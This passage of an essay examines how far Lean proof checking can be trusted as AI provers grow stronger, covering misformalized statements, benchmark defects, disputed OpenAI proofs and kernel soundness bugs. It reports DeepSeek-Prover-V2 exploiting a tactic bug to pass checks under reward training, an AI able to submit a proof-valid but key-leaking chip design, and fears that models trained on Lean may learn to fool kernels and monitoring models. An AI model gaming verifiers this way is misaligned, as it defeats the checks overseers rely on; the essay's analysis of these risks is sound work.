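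AI systems are getting better at finding such cases. In the tests Help Net Security describes, models also reviewed source code without being told which rules it should follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of this improvement comes from memory, because newer models recognised most of the older bugs from their training. On the nine bugs no model recognised, the three models found 0, 1 and 5 respectively. The same kind of review uncovered new faults, including one that could let a security chip called Caliptra run firmware it had not verified.

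One defence is to build a model that allows more than anyone expects to happen. Cryptographers did this when they assumed that an attacker could obtain full decryptions, which turned out to cover attacks through error messages. A designer worried about Rowhammer could likewise assume that one bit in each block of memory may flip at any time, add an error-correcting code, and prove that the system still works. But it is hard to know how much to allow. Attackers have since got past such codes by flipping several bits at once, yet if the model let any number of bits flip at any time, no program would be provably correct. Similarly, if any computer on the internet may contain any flaw, nobody can prove that any message is harmless.

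Restricting what the AI can do is therefore an easier way to get useful guarantees. Omohundro suggests letting an untrusted AI submit designs with proofs, which trusted systems can check before using the designs. This works well for properties that the specification covers. But many designs may satisfy the same specification, and the AI chooses which one to submit. A chip could perform every calculation correctly and still leak a key by radio, like the device in Wentworth's example. If the specification covers only the calculations, an AI trying to leak the key could submit that chip with a valid proof.

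## Theorem statements and proof checkers under pressure from AI

Pure mathematics makes no claims about the physical world, so a proof in it can hardly rest on a wrong model of that world. A computer-checked proof can still mislead people if the formal statement differs from what they meant, or if the checker accepts a wrong proof. AI now puts heavy pressure on both statements and checkers, because a system that searches hard for proofs may also find flaws in either one.

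### What Lean certifies

Most of this work uses the proof assistant Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. Mathematicians then took it up, and Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as the most widely embraced proof assistant so far. Its users share a large library of definitions and theorems called mathlib. A Lean proof goes through four steps:

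1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language, using definitions from mathlib or new ones.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof, usually as a series of tactics, which are commands such as "use induction on *n*".
3. Lean runs the tactics and assembles a proof term, an explicit derivation with every step filled in.
4. The kernel checks the proof term against the rules of Lean's logic and accepts it only if it proves the statement.

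The kernel checks the term the tactics produce and should reject it if a tactic made a mistake, so nobody has to trust the tactics or the author. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) contrasts this with asking several AI models to grade a proof written in English, since the models could all be confidently wrong together. It argues that translating a theorem into a faithful formal statement is now the bottleneck, and that proving the statement afterwards is more tractable.

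The kernel doesn't help with the bottleneck, because it only checks whether a proof establishes its statement. If a factoring theorem doesn't exclude 1 as a factor, which was the error in Smith's specification, the kernel will accept a proof that uses 1 × 14.

### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved number 124 in Lean without help. In a discussion on a forum for Lean users, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, Buzzard and Xue, 2025), Kevin Buzzard wrote that before anyone "goes crazy", somebody who knew Erdős's problems should confirm that the formal statement was right and that the literature did not already contain a solution.

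Take some different whole numbers, all at least 3, and a list of the powers of each. The problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers from these lists, with each entry used at most once. The lists must contain enough powers for this to be possible, so the problem requires the sum of 1/(*d* − 1) over the chosen numbers *d* to be at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

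In the version that Aristotle solved, each list starts with 1, which is the zeroth power of every number. For 3, 4 and 7, the combined list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. A short argument then settles the question:

1. Take any entry *x* in the combined list. The powers of *d* that are smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1).
2. Adding this up over all the chosen numbers gives at least *x* − 1, because of the requirement above.
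3. Suppose the entries before *x* can make every number up to their total. Since that total is at least *x* − 1, including *x* extends the range without leaving a gap.
4. So the lists can make every whole number, not only the large ones.

The original question, from a 1996 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, is much harder. It forbids the 1s and other small powers, so the argument above does not work. It also requires that the chosen numbers have no common factor, because if they were all even, for example, sums of their positive powers would always be even. Erdős left out the common factor requirement when he repeated the problem in two collections in 1997. Without it, the answer is obviously no unless the sums may use 1, so the problem in those collections is most naturally read as the easy version.

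Bloom resolved most of this in about three hours. He confirmed that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem that Erdős posed in at least one place, but said it was about as difficult as a competition problem. He also doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve it in the nearly thirty years it had been open. Erdős might have known the easy argument and misstated the question in 1997, though Bloom called this pure speculation.

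Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) judge the case more harshly in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, calling it a misformalization in which the AI exploited a weaker question than Erdős intended. If Bloom is right about the 1997 collections, the English source already contained the mistake and the Lean version reproduced it faithfully, so comparing the two would not have revealed it. Finding it required asking what Erdős intended, and the best evidence for that was a different paper.

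This is a mismatch of definition, and it can occur without any intention to cheat. Aristotle searched for a proof of the statement it was given, which was an easier version with a proof it could find.

### Wrong statements in benchmarks

To find out how common such errors are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five benchmarks that developers use to compare AI provers. The checks covered 13 released versions, with 10,318 problems counting every copy, and raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases (399 in one sentence of the paper), the checks also produced mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a contradiction among its hypotheses.

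Neither number is an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions and many warnings are false alarms. One benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398 certified defects, mostly because its files stated problems as axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a prover could "solve" such a problem by citing the problem itself.

Many of the warnings concern arithmetic. A function in Lean must return a value for every input, so its designers had to choose values for cases that mathematicians leave undefined. Dividing 2 by 0 gives 0. In the natural numbers, which have no negatives, 2 − 3 also gives 0. These conventions are harmless to someone who remembers them, but they can spoil a statement in two opposite ways:

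- Suppose someone wants to state that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a*, and declares *a* and *b* to be natural numbers. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the left side is 0 + 3 = 3, so the statement is false and nobody can prove it.
- Suppose someone wants to state a difficult conjecture that *f*(*n*) is never smaller than *g*(*n*), and writes *f*(*n*) − *g*(*n*) ≥ 0. In the natural numbers this is true of any *f* and *g*, and a prover can finish in one line.

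Other errors involve logic. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench required that no number smaller than *N* be a period of a certain pattern. Under the formal definition, 0 is a period of every pattern, so the hypotheses contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem was trivial to prove.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how such errors change scores, using 20 problems with certified defects that made them unprovable. Two provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B, solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek solved three and Kimina solved two, so unprovable statements lower scores. Weakened statements raise scores, since pass rates fell when the researchers switched from the benchmark ProofNet to a version in which people had repaired those statements. If a benchmark has both kinds of error, the effects could cancel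 and leave its score roughly right by accident.

For open problems, the two kinds of error don't cancel in this way, because people hear mainly about the problems that a prover solves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 formal statements of open problems are trivial by mistake. A prover too weak to solve any real open problem may solve those 20, and then all of its apparent discoveries are errors, although only 2% of the statements were wrong. A stronger prover that also solves 180 of the real problems has 20 errors among 200 successes. Better provers reduce the share of false successes, but someone still has to identify them.

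AI models can help find mistranslated statements, up to a point. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for mistranslations in 92 problems that people had already labelled. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Newer models are probably better. Provers also expose bad statements by solving them too easily, which has revealed several missing hypotheses in formal versions of Erdős's problems. The formal version of problem 480 required *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0.

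### Experts reading statements

A theorem's statement and definitions are usually far shorter than its proof, which greatly helps human reviewers. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a project that organised its work around this advantage. The conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s, says that a closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is a sphere. The project kept the final theorem statements apart from the proof files so that reviewers could judge the statements without following what the AI agents had done. Reviewers compared each statement with its source in the literature, with the definitions in mathlib and with what later steps required, and recorded any later changes.

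Reviewing a statement is harder when nobody has proved the theorem before. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. Proving existence means showing that the theory is mathematically well defined, which is one half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, remains open. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians examined the proof. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were concentrating on whether the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones.

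A week later the committee members declared themselves satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the Lean version runs to about a million lines, and a written version, which they "do not claim to fully understand", takes up 1,147 pages. They could still accept the theorem because Lean had checked the proof and they had only to judge what had been proved.

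That job turned out to be necessary. In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. To take a simpler example, a theorem stating only that some quantum field theory satisfies the standard axioms would be too weak, because a theory of particles that never interact also satisfies them, and mathematicians have known how to construct one for decades. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The first formal statement was a poor definition of success, but the AI had not exploited its weakness.

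Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist who writes a blog at Columbia University, thinks even the stronger result is not the one required for the prize. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official problem description excludes "weak existence", also called compactness. A compactness argument shows that a sequence of approximations must have at least one limit, but it may reveal little about that limit. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, ... stays between −1 and 1, so some part of it must settle to a limit, but those bounds alone don't show whether the limit is 1 or −1. Woit says OpenAI proved only this kind of existence.

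The official description makes an exception for proofs that also establish properties of the limit, and gives the mass gap and the standard axioms as examples. The dispute is about whether the properties established in this proof are enough. Woit says they are not comparable to a mass gap, while the committee accepted that the limit is Yang–Mills theory. The committee's judgement carries some weight because one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description with Edward Witten. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", but that does not settle whether it meets the description's wording.

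Neither side's case depends on a mistake in the proof. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit complains that the committee mostly checked that the Lean code agreed with OpenAI's claims in English. But in a comment under that post, he accepts that an AI-written mathematics paper with a Lean proof of something new and important must contain something worthwhile.

OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem led to a different complaint. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents solved it in 88 hours. The official problem can be solved by proving any one of four statements. In two of them, smooth flows always stay smooth, and in the other two, they can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of breakdown, meaning that a flow develops a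 singularity in finite time, along with a formal version of the proof in Lean.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found the published material narrower than the announcement. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and that OpenAI suggested its models may have found two different proofs.

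If so, the theorem is still proved, but Lean never checked the argument in the paper, which people study to learn why the theorem is true. The statement "the proof is checked in Lean" can therefore be true and still mislead readers into thinking that the paper's argument was checked.

Most AI-written theorems do not get this much attention. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that AI-written Lean code gives an important signal only after people have tested it, and that nobody had yet systematically tested the code for these papers. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence for Lean, since three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six.

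### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

All of this assumes that the kernel accepts only valid proofs. In July 2026, it accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, and triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 6, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

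Ramana Kumar published the disproof on July 25, knowing that it was invalid. He had produced it with the help of AI. It exploited a fault in the kernel to prove "False", a statement that is never true, so the same fault could be used to prove any theorem. The disproof also passed a version of nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs, that was only a week old.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes de Moura's explanation at length. Lean lets people define new types of object in terms of other types, and the kernel skipped a check on one complicated form of definition. nanoda performed that check but left out an unrelated one elsewhere. Its developers had already fixed their fault, but the older version was still in circulation, and the disproof combined the two. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the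 AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour. De Moura described the fault as a bug in the implementation, not a hole in Lean's theory. On that account, the mismatch was between the checker and the formal rules it was meant to enforce.

De Moura still recommends a second checker, because fooling both required two separate faults. But the case also shows that adding checkers gives limited protection. Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in a million faulty proofs. If the mistakes in the proofs are accidental and the checkers' faults are unrelated, both will accept about one faulty proof in a trillion. Those odds don't apply to someone who searches for a proof that passes both checkers, because they need to find only one that exploits both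 faults.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he did not want to gloat about the case, because people have found similar faults in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. One of them is Rocq, which checked Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries. Tristan Stérin has reported seven bugs in Rocq's kernel, which he found with Claude.

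### A month of kernel repairs

The Collatz fault was one of several. The table lists five problems that Lean's developers fixed within a month, as described in their release notes for July 22, July 28 and August 21. The table includes comparator, a tool that checks proofs from untrusted authors by running their code in isolation, comparing the resulting theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, and checking which axioms the proof uses.

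| Fixed | Fault | Protection from other tools |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Hostile code running alongside the kernel could trick it | Comparator avoided the problem |
| July 28 | The kernel skipped a check on a complicated form of definition | An up-to-date nanoda caught it, but comparator alone did not |
| August 21 | The kernel could misjudge whether something was a proposition | nanoda made the same mistake |
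| August 21 | Stored results of earlier comparisons could make a later one wrong | nanoda caught it |
| August 21 | A full memory counter could corrupt the kernel's data on large machines | nanoda was not affected |

AI helped people find at least three of these. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the first, and Kumar used AI on the second. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the fourth with the company's internal models and reported it. An OpenAI agent then turned it into two different proofs of False.

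The third row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on independent checkers, because one invalid proof passed both programs. Programmers who solve the same problem separately can make the same mistake. A third checker, lean4lean, probably did not have this fault, but it did have the one behind the Collatz disproof, because its developers had copied that part of its design from the official kernel.

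Faults outside the kernel can matter too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a very short proof of the theorem as correct. The security company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and traced it to the function Lean uses to extract pieces of text. An ordinary user would have seen the same blue ticks as for a valid proof, even though the kernel's logic was not at fault.

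In these cases, people were looking for faults or testing code. An earlier bug was discovered through proofs that an AI had submitted as real solutions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a fault in a tactic called "apply?", which could report success when the kernel had not checked the theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. DeepSeek had trained the model with rewards for proofs that Lean accepted, which favours whatever passes the check. The model used the fault without being asked to, though three proofs don't show that it had a general strategy of cheating.

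### Can the checkers stay ahead?

Proof assistants have a good record on repairs. An hour is very fast to repair a fault of this kind, and an invalid proof does no lasting harm if people can recheck it with a corrected kernel. Lean's developers (2026) also encourage anyone to write a new kernel, since disagreements between kernels expose bugs that would go unnoticed in either one alone. The Lean Kernel Arena tests kernels on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept. After the August faults, the official kernel gained extra checks on the rules it generates for new definitions.

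A longer-term aim is to prove a kernel correct. That would require an exact account of Lean's logic, which is still incomplete. The complicated definitions behind the Collatz fault are among the last areas that lean4lean has yet to formalise. In those areas, the rules of the logic are in practice whatever the official kernel accepts. Everyone agrees that a proof of False is a fault, because no acceptable logic could contain one. But if two kernels disagreed about something less dramatic, there might be no written definition to check them against.

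Two specialists, Max and Thomas, disagree about whether people can keep up, and have bet $256 on it. As they describe in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, the bet is on whether, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-written Lean proof that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it for 48 hours or more before anyone finds the flaw.

Max, who has studied formal methods for about eight years, expects this to happen. AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean proofs, because a computer can check the results, and models trained with rewards often learn to cheat. Max is unsure whether OpenAI's researchers found all of their kernel bugs by looking for them, or found some because a model was exploiting them in training. Both authors worry that a model that has learned to get false proofs past the kernel, and past other AI models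 that monitor it, may also be good at deceiving people.

Thomas, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but bets that experts would spot a false proof quickly. A proof that exploits the kernel has to exist as an ordinary file of definitions and derivations, which investigators can examine without running any of the author's code. They can inspect it in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel is unlikely to look normal in all of them. If someone writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Both human reviewers and Claude could see that Kumar's disproof was a cheat.

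Thomas's argument is convincing for the case in the bet, where a famous result attracts experts who already have reason to be suspicious. It applies less well to proofs that nobody reads. Thomas points out that an AI can write a hundred million lines of Lean. A false lemma deep inside a routine proof about software would not prompt any discussion, so people would depend on the kernels alone.

Thomas also admits to saying little about wrong statements, which count towards the bet too. More kernels would not catch these, because every kernel would correctly accept the proof. The two authors suggest that mathematicians treat each new definition in a formal proof as suspiciously as they would a new axiom.
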